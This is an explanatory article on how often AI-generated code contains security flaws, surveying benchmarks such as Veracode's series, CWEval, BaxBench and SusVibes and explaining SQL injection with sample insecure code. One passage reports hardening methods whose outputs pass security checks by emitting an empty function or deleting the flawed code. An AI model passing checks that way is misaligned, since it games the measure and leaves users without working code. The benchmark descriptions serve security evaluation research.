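# How often AI-generated code contains security flaws, and whether newer models do better

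## What a vulnerability rate measures

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, write programs from a description or a half-finished file. Some of these programs contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. On tasks where a security mistake is easy to make, the best-known studies found vulnerabilities in 40 to 45% of programs. Newer models write more code that both works and withstands attack, but every model family still writes some code that works and is open to attack.

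Pearce and colleagues measured the 40% rate for GitHub Copilot in 2021. The 45% is an average over more than 100 models that the security firm Veracode (2025) tested. Veracode's *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) gives a mean pass rate of 56%, or a failure rate of 44%, which is nearly the same. The evidence of improvement comes largely from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), in which Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues gave one fixed set of tasks to 32 models released between early 2024 and August 2026. Plotting all these numbers on one graph would be a mistake, because each depends on what the researchers asked the models to write and how they decided that an answer was insecure.

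### A flaw that ordinary tests miss

SQL injection is the standard example. It happens when a program builds a database query from text a user typed, and that text changes what the query means. The two Python functions below look up an item belonging to a given user. The query comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, a reference entry on this flaw.

```python
# Insecure: joins the user's text into the command
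def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner +
             "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

# Secure: passes the user's text as parameters
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

Suppose a user called wiley searches for `name' OR 'a'='a`. In the insecure version, the quotation mark after `name` closes the string early, and the database treats the rest as a further condition. Because 'a' always equals 'a', wiley gets every row in the table, including other users' rows. In the secure version, the database receives the command and the values separately, so it treats the whole search string as an item name and finds no match.

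A functional test checks that a program does its job. Here it might store a lamp for wiley, call the function and check that it returns the lamp. Both versions pass. A tester could find the difference by chance with a name like O'Reilly, whose apostrophe breaks the joined query, but many test suites don't include such a name.

Researchers label such flaws by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains. SQL injection is CWE-89. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and log injection (CWE-117) also recur in studies of generated code. In cross-site scripting, a program places untrusted text in a web page, where it runs as code. In log injection, untrusted text in a log lets an attacker forge entries. The numbers are not a ranking. Each entry describes the mistake, its consequences and its remedies, usually with sample code. MITRE's *CWE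 List Version 4.20* held 944 weaknesses, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 at the end of October.

MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Many studies call a program vulnerable if it contains a weakness, whether or not an attacker could reach the faulty line.

### Tasks, prompt, judge and count

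Any vulnerability rate depends on four choices: the tasks, the prompt, the judge (the person, tool or test that decides whether a program is insecure) and the programs included in the count.

Most programming exercises, such as writing a function to sort a list, offer little chance to introduce a security flaw. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, note that simple benchmarks such as HumanEval yield security scores near 100% for this reason. Security researchers therefore choose tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, compiled 130 Python prompts covering 75 CWEs. They derived prompts from 85 published examples of insecure code, most of them from the documentation of code scanners, and wrote another 45 themselves. A vulnerability rate on tasks like these measures how often a model makes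 such mistakes when given the opportunity, and is a poor guide to the share of flawed programs in everyday work.

The prompt has a modest effect on the results, but one large enough to complicate comparisons. Researchers who want to copy ordinary use don't mention security in the prompt; Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, even kept words like "safe" out of their variable names. When they added a sentence telling the model to write secure code without vulnerabilities, the share of Claude 3.5 Haiku's programs that worked and were secure rose from 43.2% to 47.1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 39.6% to 36.9%, as fewer of its programs worked at all.

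The choice of which programs to count can decide the result, because code that does nothing contains no vulnerability. Dai and colleagues applied a hardening method, CodeGuard+, to a model that had solved a file-handling task insecurely. The new answer consisted of the import lines and an empty function. It passes every security check, and it raises the score in a benchmark that counts all programs. They also inspected 63 programs that another method, PromSec, had turned from working and insecure into secure and broken. In 92% of them, PromSec had simply removed the code that contained the flaw.

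### Judges and their errors

Static analysis searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. Studies usually use CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer; Bandit and Bearer are alternatives. A typical rule for SQL injection traces user input through the program and flags it if it reaches a query without passing a safeguard. The largest studies rely on static analysis because it is fast and repeatable.

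Static analysis both misses flaws and flags secure code. MITRE warns that an analyzer may raise a false alarm because it fails to recognise a proper check, or may miss a query that runs through a library it cannot analyse. Peng and colleagues examined a CodeQL rule that detects sloppy checks on web addresses by looking for particular Python constructions such as `startswith`. The rule missed two insecure programs with slightly different code and flagged a secure one. Flaws of omission are even harder to detect. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing authorization check or salt often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

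Even when an analyzer correctly flags a flaw, attackers may be unable to exploit it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveys 246 security analyzers and finds that only 11.8% have developers who claim to have detected even one exploitable vulnerability. A static analysis score is best read as a proxy for security, which is how *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) treats its own CodeQL results.

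A human reviewer can notice what is missing, but manual review is slow and reviewers have to decide what counts as a vulnerability. Dai and colleagues fault CodeQL for not flagging a function that runs a shell script supplied by the caller, which they class as command injection (CWE-78). But the task had asked for a function that does this. Whether it is a vulnerability depends on who the caller is, which the code alone does not show.

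A dynamic security test runs the program on a hostile input to see whether the attack works. For the query above, the test would search for `name' OR 'a'='a` and fail the program if other people's rows came back, however the code was written. A failure means the attack worked, so false alarms should be rare, though Peng and colleagues detect some denial-of-service flaws with a time limit, which a merely slow program could presumably exceed. A pass is weaker evidence because the test covers only the attacks its author thought of, usually for one type of flaw, and the program may have a different one. Someone also has to build the tests for each task, which keeps these benchmarks small.

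A vulnerability rate depends on how the code is checked. Siddiq and Santos gave their 130 prompts to GitHub Copilot and checked the same output three ways. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 24 programs (18.46%), Bandit in 14 (10.77%) and manual inspection in 96 (73.84%), four times the CodeQL rate. Even the manual figure counts only the weakness each prompt was built around, and it includes programs that may not work.

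Siddiq and Santos ran InCoder, an open model, through the same procedure and got 15.38%, 9.23% and 67.69%. Copilot did slightly worse under all three judges. A tool that misses most flaws might therefore still be useful for comparing two models, as they suggest, which is a reason to read trends only within a series that keeps its tasks and judge fixed. I would not rely on this heavily, because a newer model may write in a style that the tool's rules do not cover. Dai and colleagues also found that the ranking of hardening methods changed with the judge. On GPT-4o's answers to a general coding benchmark of 1,140 tasks, CodeQL passed 99% of programs, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%.

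They also checked a small sample from one hardened version of Mistral-7B by hand, and compared the static analyzers with two LLM judges. They report drawing 44 programs, but their published counts add up to 42, half of them vulnerable. The last column below gives the vulnerability rate that each judge alone would have produced.

| Judge | Flagged among 21 vulnerable programs | Flagged among 21 secure programs | Resulting vulnerability rate |
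|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 | 12% |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (LLM) | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Llama3.3-70B (LLM) | 21 | 21 | 100% |

Manual review found vulnerabilities in 50% of the programs. Bearer's rate came closest to this, but partly by luck, because its six false alarms offset half of its twelve misses. Llama caught every vulnerable program by flagging all the programs. Both LLMs date from 2024, and a current model would probably judge better. With 42 programs the percentages are rough, but a spread from 5% to 100% is hard to attribute to sample size.

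### Three measures for code that works

Because broken code can pass for secure code, recent studies run functional tests and security tests on the same programs. Take *N* programs, of which *W* work and *S* both work and pass the security tests. Three measures follow:

$$\text{functional-and-secure rate} = \frac{S}{N}$$

$$\text{functionality-security gap} = \frac{W - S}{N}$$

$$\text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{W - S}{W}$$

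Peng and colleagues call the functional-and-secure rate func-sec@k. *Smarter, but Not Safer*, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, introduced the other two measures, the gap and the conditional vulnerability rate. The gap is the share of all programs that pass their functional tests but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of insecure programs among only those that pass. Comparing models on this rate can mislead, because a stronger model solves more tasks, so its rate covers a different and perhaps harder set of them.

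The *k* in func-sec@k is the number of attempts the model gets at each task. Researchers draw *n* programs per task, count the *c* that work and are secure, and estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed:

$$\text{func-sec@}k = \text{average over tasks of } \left[ 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With one attempt, the formula reduces to *c/n*, the plain share. The score rises quickly with more attempts. If 2 programs out of 10 succeed, it is 20% at *k* = 1 and 78% at *k* = 5. Cannavale and colleagues mainly report scores for ten attempts, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues report them for one and fifty, and scores for different *k* are not comparable. Beyond one attempt, the gap also changes meaning and becomes the expected share of tasks on which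 the model produced at least one program that works but none that both works and is secure. The one-attempt score is the closest match for a developer who accepts the first suggestion.

The measures can give different results. In a hypothetical example, an old model and a new one each write 100 programs, with one attempt per task.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 80 | 95 |
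| Programs that work and are secure | 60 | 71 |
| Functional-and-secure rate | 60% | 71% |
| Functionality-security gap | 20 points | 24 points |
| Conditional vulnerability rate | 25% (20 of 80) | 25.3% (24 of 95) |

Whether security has improved depends on the aim. It has improved for someone who wants secure working programs, since there are 11 more of them. But there are also 4 more insecure programs that pass their tests, so it has not improved for someone worried about such code going into use. The chance that a working program is insecure is about the same as before, one in four.

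The plain vulnerability rate, which counts all 100 programs, could rise or fall on the same data, depending on how the judge treats broken programs. The old model wrote 20 broken programs and the new one wrote 5. The rate would rise from 20% to 24% if the judge passed every broken program, and fall from 40% to 29% if it flagged every one.

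## Coding tasks checked by code analysis, 2021 to 2026

The 40% security flaw rate for GitHub Copilot and Veracode's 45% rate come from similar experiments. In both, researchers gave a model unfinished code and checked the completed program for one particular weakness, mostly by static analysis. Neither study tested whether the code worked.

### GitHub Copilot in 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested Copilot in August 2021, when it was still a technical preview. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short unfinished program that a careless completion would make vulnerable in one particular way. One stops where a web application has to remove an email address from a database. The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each scenario and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile, which left 1,689 programs from three experiments.

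| Experiment | What varied | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 18 types of weakness, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44.0%) |
| Prompt | Wording and surrounding code of one SQL injection task | 17 | 407 | 152 (37.3%) |
| Domain | Six types of hardware weakness, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28.3%) |
| Total | | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (40.6%) |

The paper reports that 40.73% of all suggestions were vulnerable, slightly more than the share calculated from its own counts. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable about as often, in 39% of scenarios.

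For the weakness experiment, Pearce and colleagues used MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. They left out seven, including missing authorization, mostly because a single file of code doesn't contain enough information to judge them. Of the other 18, the rarest was cross-site scripting, found in 19% of the programs that could have had it. The most common, at 88%, was a memory error in C, in which a program requests memory and uses it without checking that the request succeeded. Half of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs. When a scenario called for storing passwords, Copilot often scrambled them with MD5, a method that experts once considered secure but abandoned long ago. The researchers suspect that Copilot learned this from old, unmaintained code.

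The prompt experiment is the most informative of the three for people who use such tools. The researchers took one database task, for which 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection, and changed one thing at a time. When they added a securely written database function elsewhere in the file, none of 18 programs was vulnerable. When the added function was insecure, 17 of 18 were, an increase too large to be chance. Copilot was built to continue a file in the way that best matches what is already there, and it evidently copied the secure or insecure style of the added function. Other changes had less effect, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Misspelling words in the file raised the count to 13 of 23, and a comment asking for the job to be done "in a secure manner" raised it to 10 of 25. With so few programs per prompt, the rise from 6 to 10 could easily be chance.

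In the domain experiment, Copilot wrote Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The lower rate in this experiment is hard to interpret because Copilot had trouble writing valid Verilog. It produced no valid programs in one scenario, three in another, and four in a third.

CodeQL checked about three quarters of the programs in the weakness experiment. The researchers checked the rest by hand, along with all the Verilog. They looked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted, although many programs had others. If Copilot built an unsafe query but stopped before running it, they counted the program as secure. Both rules lower the measured rate, so 40% may well be too low for these scenarios.

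The average is probably much too high for ordinary code, since most code gives no opening for these mistakes. It also depends on the mix of scenarios, because each weakness got three regardless of how common it is in practice. Dropping the C memory error alone would cut the rate in the weakness experiment from 44% to 41%. Pearce and colleagues call the scenarios artificial and note that real projects supply far more context, which their prompt experiment suggests could matter a great deal. They did not ask programmers to complete the same scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether Copilot did worse than a person would have.

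The scenarios are more useful for comparing versions of Copilot. Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the study with a later version, and the share of vulnerable suggestions fell from about 36% to about 27%. This is early evidence of improvement on fixed tasks, but they also used a newer version of CodeQL, which could have affected the result. Pearce and colleagues had also put their scenarios and Copilot's answers online, where later models could have trained on them.

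### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode has run the longest series of tests of this kind. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses (SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography, meaning the use of a broken or risky encryption method). Each task is a function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing code should do, such as fetch the row of a users table that matches a given id. The prompt doesn't mention security.

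Veracode compiles each answer and runs its own static analyzer on those that compile. It didn't review the results by hand because it chose weaknesses that the analyzer detects accurately. Some of the code that compiles does the wrong thing, but Veracode checked a small sample and found almost no such code that passed as secure. Veracode sells the analyzer, so it has a commercial interest in a high failure rate.

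The pass rates below are shares of tasks on which the analyzer did not find the targeted flaw.

| Edition | Average | Best model | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | – | 86% | 80% | 14% | 12% |
| October 2025 | 57% | GPT-5 Mini, 72% | – | – | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | – | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
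| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 73% | 87% | 84% | 18% | 13% |

The first edition covered models dating from 2023 onwards. The earlier models often wrote code that did not compile, while the later ones almost always wrote code that did, but the security of the code had hardly changed. Veracode attributed this to training data. Programmers rarely publish code that doesn't compile, but they publish a lot of insecure code, so models learn to treat both secure and insecure code as normal. Java had the lowest pass rate, at 29%, perhaps because so much public Java code was written before SQL injection was widely known.

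In October 2025 Veracode tested 20 recent models, which scored 57% on average. Fifteen scored between 50 and 59%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 reached 72% and 70%. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported no further progress. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were within the margin of error of GPT-4.1, which had scored 59%, so OpenAI's newer models had apparently lost most of GPT-5's gain. By July the average was 56%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), and six of the 11 models tested scored between 50 and 53%. In the latest edition, Veracode (2026) reported the first meaningful gain since the series began, to 62%.

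### Why the average sits near 50%

The 55% average combines very different results for different types of flaw. In July 2026, models passed about 85% of the tasks on cryptography and SQL injection, but only about 14% of those on cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode gave each pair half the tasks, which puts the average near 50%. If it had tested only the easier pair, the average would have been about 85%.

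The two pairs differ in the information a model needs. A parameterized query is safe whether or not the input comes from an attacker, so the model can always write one. For the other pair, the model has to work out which variables hold untrusted text, and Veracode concedes that a single function often doesn't contain that information. Some of these failures are therefore due to information missing from the prompt. But a cautious programmer could still clean every value before logging it, so the missing information doesn't excuse all of them.

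Copilot's results in 2021 were the opposite. Cross-site scripting was its rarest flaw, in 19% of programs, while 58% of its programs in the SQL injection scenarios of the weakness experiment were vulnerable. Models may well have improved at database queries since then, but it is much less likely that their failure rate on cross-site scripting rose from 19% to 85%. The tasks and the rules for judging them were different. Pearce and colleagues, for example, counted a web page as secure if it passed the user's name to a template that might clean it.

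### How much improved in October 2026

Each task is worth 1.25 points, so the rise from 56% to 62% equals about five more tasks per model. If each model answers each task once, chance alone would typically move a single model's score by about four points, so a rise of this size in one model would be close to noise. Averaging over 18 models removes most of this variation, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

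A change in the list of models could also explain the higher average in October, since Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Vonk (2026) raises this point in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. However, the lowest scores in October were between 44 and 50%, whereas the lowest in July was 50%, so the gain came from higher-scoring models and not from dropping weak ones.

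Vonk also noticed that the pass rates for the four weaknesses don't average out to the headline rate, as they should if each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks. In October 2026 they average 50.4%, nearly 12 points below the headline rate of 62.1%. The 18 models' individual scores do average 62.1%, so the headline rate itself is sound. The discrepancy dates back to the first edition, where the four rates average 48% and the headline rate is 55%.

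The most likely explanation is that the headline figure covers recent models, while the breakdowns pool all models Veracode has tested since 2023. In the July 2026 figures, models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no mixture of the two can produce 56%. The spring update also describes pass rates since 2023 as "hovering between 45% and 55%", which would put the average of all models near 50%, close to the breakdown figures.

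If this is right, the breakdowns badly understate recent progress. By spring 2026 Veracode had tested more than 150 models, so 18 new ones would have to pass about 40% of the cross-site scripting tasks to lift the pooled rate from 15 to 18%. Whether or not the averages are pooled, the best models must be far above them. A model that passes 73% of 80 tasks has passed at least 18 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection, even if it passed all the others. That is 45%, three times the average in the table. According to Vonk, Veracode hasn't published the weighting behind its headline figure, so the pooling remains an inference.

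Vonk, who takes the breakdowns at face value, reports that the gain is mostly in cross-site scripting. That is plausible, because cross-site scripting usually has a standard fix, such as inserting text into a page with a command that never runs it as code. Log injection has no equally simple fix, and its published rate has stayed at 12 or 13%.

### Records and model families

The 73% score Veracode announced in October 2026 beat the previous record by one percentage point, or at most about one task. The previous record was GPT-5 Mini's 72%, which Veracode (2025) had announced as the highest score so far. In the October 2026 announcement, Veracode instead cited "the previous high of 68%", which was only the best score in July 2026.

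Progress looks quite different across developers. The table compares leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The score for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 49% | GPT-5, 70% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 62% | GPT-5.5, 68% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 73% | GPT-6 Sol, 73% |

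Anthropic's Opus models showed the clearest improvement in the series, gaining 24 points, or about 19 tasks, in a year. Before that, every Claude model from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 had scored between 49 and 53%. OpenAI made its big gain with GPT-5 in August 2025 and has added only about three points since. Much of the rise in the overall average could therefore be other developers catching up to the level OpenAI had already reached.

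### Size and reasoning

In the first edition, small, medium and large models all averaged about 51%, with "large" meaning over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In July 2026 large models averaged 53% and small ones 51%. Vonk reports that by October large models had reached 55%, while small ones stayed at 51%. These results weaken Veracode's early finding that size makes no difference. It is hard to tell whether size itself is responsible, because the newest and most heavily trained models tend to be large. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so anyone comparing models by size has to guess those sizes or leave the models out.

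Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, averaged 56% in July 2026, against 51% for other models. Veracode suggests that the extra steps act as a kind of internal code review. The best support for this is from October 2025 tests of the GPT-5 family, in which GPT-5-chat, the version without reasoning, scored 52%, 18 points below GPT-5.

Other scores from the same edition are evidence against Veracode's hypothesis about reasoning. OpenAI's o4 Mini, a reasoning model, scored 59%, the same as GPT-4.1, which does not reason. Setting o4 Mini to reason for longer made no difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, which also reason, scored 59% and 55%. Veracode's other hypothesis, based on OpenAI publishing GPT-5's results in hacking competitions, is that OpenAI had trained the model on security problems. Reasoning may help mainly when a model has also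 learned what to look for. The five-point gap between the groups with and without reasoning isn't enough to tell, because the groups contain different models, and the group without reasoning may contain more of the older ones.

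## Tests that run the code and attack it

Several benchmarks run the generated code to see whether it works and whether an attack on it succeeds. CWEval, which Peng and colleagues built, is the most useful for tracking how models change over time, because two research groups have run it on successive versions of the same model families.

### How CWEval tests a program

CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 weaknesses in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task, the model receives the imports it may use, the opening line of a function and a comment describing what the function should do, then writes the rest of the function. The prompt doesn't mention security.

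Each task has one functional test and one security test, which targets a single flaw. For a logging function, the functional test might write a message and check that it appears in the log, while the security test might write a message containing a line break and check whether it creates a forged second entry. Each task also has two reference solutions, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both, which shows that the task can be solved securely.

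### Two studies of model families

Cannavale and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, generating ten programs per task with each model. With one attempt per task, the functionality-security gap (the share of programs that work but are insecure) fell from 36.0% for GPT-4 Turbo to 14.4% for GPT-5.2. With ten attempts, the gap was 10% for the newest GPT model, 17.7% for the newest Claude Sonnet and 25.2% for the newest Llama. The gap narrowed significantly for GPT and Claude but not for Llama.

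The paper calls the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about five points, but that figure matches only the first upgrade in each family. From the oldest model to the newest, the same statistical analysis shows a narrowing of 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude, which is too large to call marginal. The Llama result is also limited, since the series ends with Llama 4 Scout. The researchers chose that model because one larger model in its generation was too big for their hardware and another was unavailable.

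Santos de Moura and colleagues ran a larger study on the same tasks. They drew 100 programs per task from each of 32 models, or 380,800 in all. The models come from OpenAI, Google and five developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to run. The table shows how the gap changed in each family's flagship models, with one attempt per task.

| Family | Oldest, middle and newest flagship | Oldest to middle (points) | Oldest to newest (points) |
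|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V3.2, V4 Pro | −1.1* | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5, M3 | +1.0* | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3 Coder, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 4.7, GLM 5.2 | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5* | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7* |

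\* Not statistically significant.

The functional-and-secure rate rose in every family, but no family closed the gap. The changes aren't directly comparable across families, because the OpenAI models span more than two years and the MiniMax models less than six months. The changes of four to six points are also less certain than the larger ones, because the researchers ran 14 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive.

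OpenAI's gap shrank from 30 to 13 points, but the whole improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 months later, has a gap about three points wider than GPT-5's.

Google's results look much worse on this measure than they are. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that work rose from 69% to 94%. The gap, which is the share of programs that work but are insecure, barely moved and is now 28 points, the widest of any newest flagship. Subtracting the gap from the share that works gives the share that is both working and secure, which rose from about 38% to 66%, the largest gain in the study. The conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are insecure, fell from about 45% to 30%.

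These results also suggest that open-weight models are improving, since all five open-weight families in the larger study did. Llama was the only open-weight family that Cannavale and colleagues had data on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, has nearly the same gap as Llama 4 Scout.

Security improves less reliably from one version to the next than it does over the long run. Santos de Moura and colleagues also measured the gap with fifty attempts per task, as the share of tasks on which a model produced working code but never a secure version. On this measure, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot all got worse by four to seven percentage points at the middle version before recovering.

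### Flagship and compact models

Most developers sell a smaller or cheaper model alongside their flagship. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 such pairs, with one attempt and with fifty, for a total of 22 comparisons. The gaps did not differ significantly in 13 comparisons, and the smaller or cheaper model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine.

The exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap was about five points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Google released Flash six months after Pro, so the difference may reflect age as much as size.

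Among the newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap six points wider than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced working code almost as often as V4 Pro, but its gap was also six points wider, so a developer who looked only at functional tests would miss the difference. With Qwen 3.5, however, the 27-billion-parameter version had about the same gap as the 397-billion-parameter version.

Models with the same gap between working and secure code can differ in security. GLM 4.7 Flash matched GLM 4.7's gap only because it produced both working code and secure code less often, by similar amounts. The gap can also narrow without a bigger model. DeepSeek V3.2 is the same size as V3, but its gap with fifty attempts was 11 points narrower.

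### Why some flaws persist and others return

Nearly every model in both studies still produces code vulnerable to log injection and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). In response splitting, a program puts untrusted text containing line breaks into the header of a web server's reply, which lets an attacker write the rest of the reply. Removing the line breaks prevents both flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the failures and found that the generated code wrote the user's message into the log unchanged. In the header tasks, they found that the code checked that the value was of the right type but left its line breaks in.

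Models can probably write this fix, since GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs on the header tasks. Cannavale and colleagues blame patterns learned from insecure public code, which models follow unless the prompt mentions security.

On cross-site scripting tasks, by contrast, recent OpenAI flagships and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 wrote no vulnerable working programs, while Qwen models still failed nearly every task. This supports the suspicion that Veracode's published pass rate of 15 to 18% for cross-site scripting badly understates how well the best recent models do.

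Many other failures occur because the model does whatever the prompt or the programming language makes easiest. One set of tasks involves YAML, a text format for settings files. Some YAML loaders will run code hidden in a file, so they are dangerous to use on files from strangers (CWE-502). The Python prompt imports such a loader, and 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because the models used it. About one program in five called the safe loader instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working programs was insecure.

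A similar contrast appears in tasks on checking digital signatures. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm to accept, and only 4% of working Python programs were insecure, compared with 73% in Go. Pearce and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2021, when Copilot copied the style of whichever database function was already in the file. This tendency also means that part of the measured failure rate reflects the benchmark's choice of imports, though real projects contain unsafe imports too.

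Newer models have also introduced flaws that older ones avoided. In one task, which asks for a program that searches a text for whatever the user types, older models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek wrote code that treats the search term as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This is more flexible, but some patterns take a very long time to evaluate. In many languages, matching `(a+)+$` against thirty a's followed by a b makes the computer try hundreds of millions of ways to divide up the a's. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can freeze the program with one request.

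Out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data, also returned in newer models. None of the working programs from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks had this flaw, but all of those from GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to more elaborate memory handling in the newer models' C and C++ code. Several weaknesses in CWEval have only one or two tasks, so a single change in coding style can move the rate from 0 to 100%.

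### Could the models have trained on the tasks?

CWEval is public and older than most of the models in these studies, so its tasks may be in their training data. Both groups of researchers argue that this can't explain the bad results. If anything, a model that had seen the tasks should do better on log injection, and almost none does. A model that had memorised the secure reference solutions would presumably have reproduced the one for log injection too, so wholesale memorisation is unlikely.

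Despite the reply, the good results remain open to doubt, because training on similar tasks could account for some of the improvement, as Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's gain is easier to trust than the others, because Veracode's separate set of tasks shows the same jump with GPT-5 and little progress afterwards.

### Whole applications and real projects

CWEval's functions are short and standalone. For *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) had models write the complete backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. They combined 28 applications with 14 software frameworks in six languages to get 392 tasks. One application is a calculator. A functional test sends it `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that it returns 5. One attack sends `10**10**10`, a number so large that computing it would exhaust the server's resources, and another sends a Python command to see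 whether the calculator runs it.

OpenAI's o1 wrote a working backend for about 60% of the tasks. o3-mini had the highest score for code that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 35%. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working backends. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

Much AI coding now happens inside existing projects, where a coding agent (a model that can read files, run commands and revise its work) adds a feature on request. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 such requests. They took Python projects whose developers had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. The agent gets a description of the missing feature and has to write it. The projects average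 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average about 175 lines.

The project's existing tests check whether the new feature works, and the tests its developers added with the fix check whether the flaw is back. The researchers kept a task only if the original vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. They also rewrote security tests that only one particular solution could pass.

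The SWE-Agent framework with Claude 4 Sonnet, the combination that most often produced working code, built a working feature in 57.0% of tasks and a working and secure one in 11.8%, so 79% of its working features were vulnerable. One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, which would pass an ordinary functional test, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

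Every task in SusVibes is a feature that a human developer first implemented with a security flaw, so the original developers would score zero. SusVibes therefore shows that agents repeat many mistakes that people made, but it can't show that agents make more mistakes than people do.

### Newer agents on the same kind of task

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents, maintains an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists scores up to May 2026. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) add results up to September. The percentages appear to be out of 179 tasks, because the company excludes tasks whose security tests are unfairly strict.

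| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 65% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
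| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
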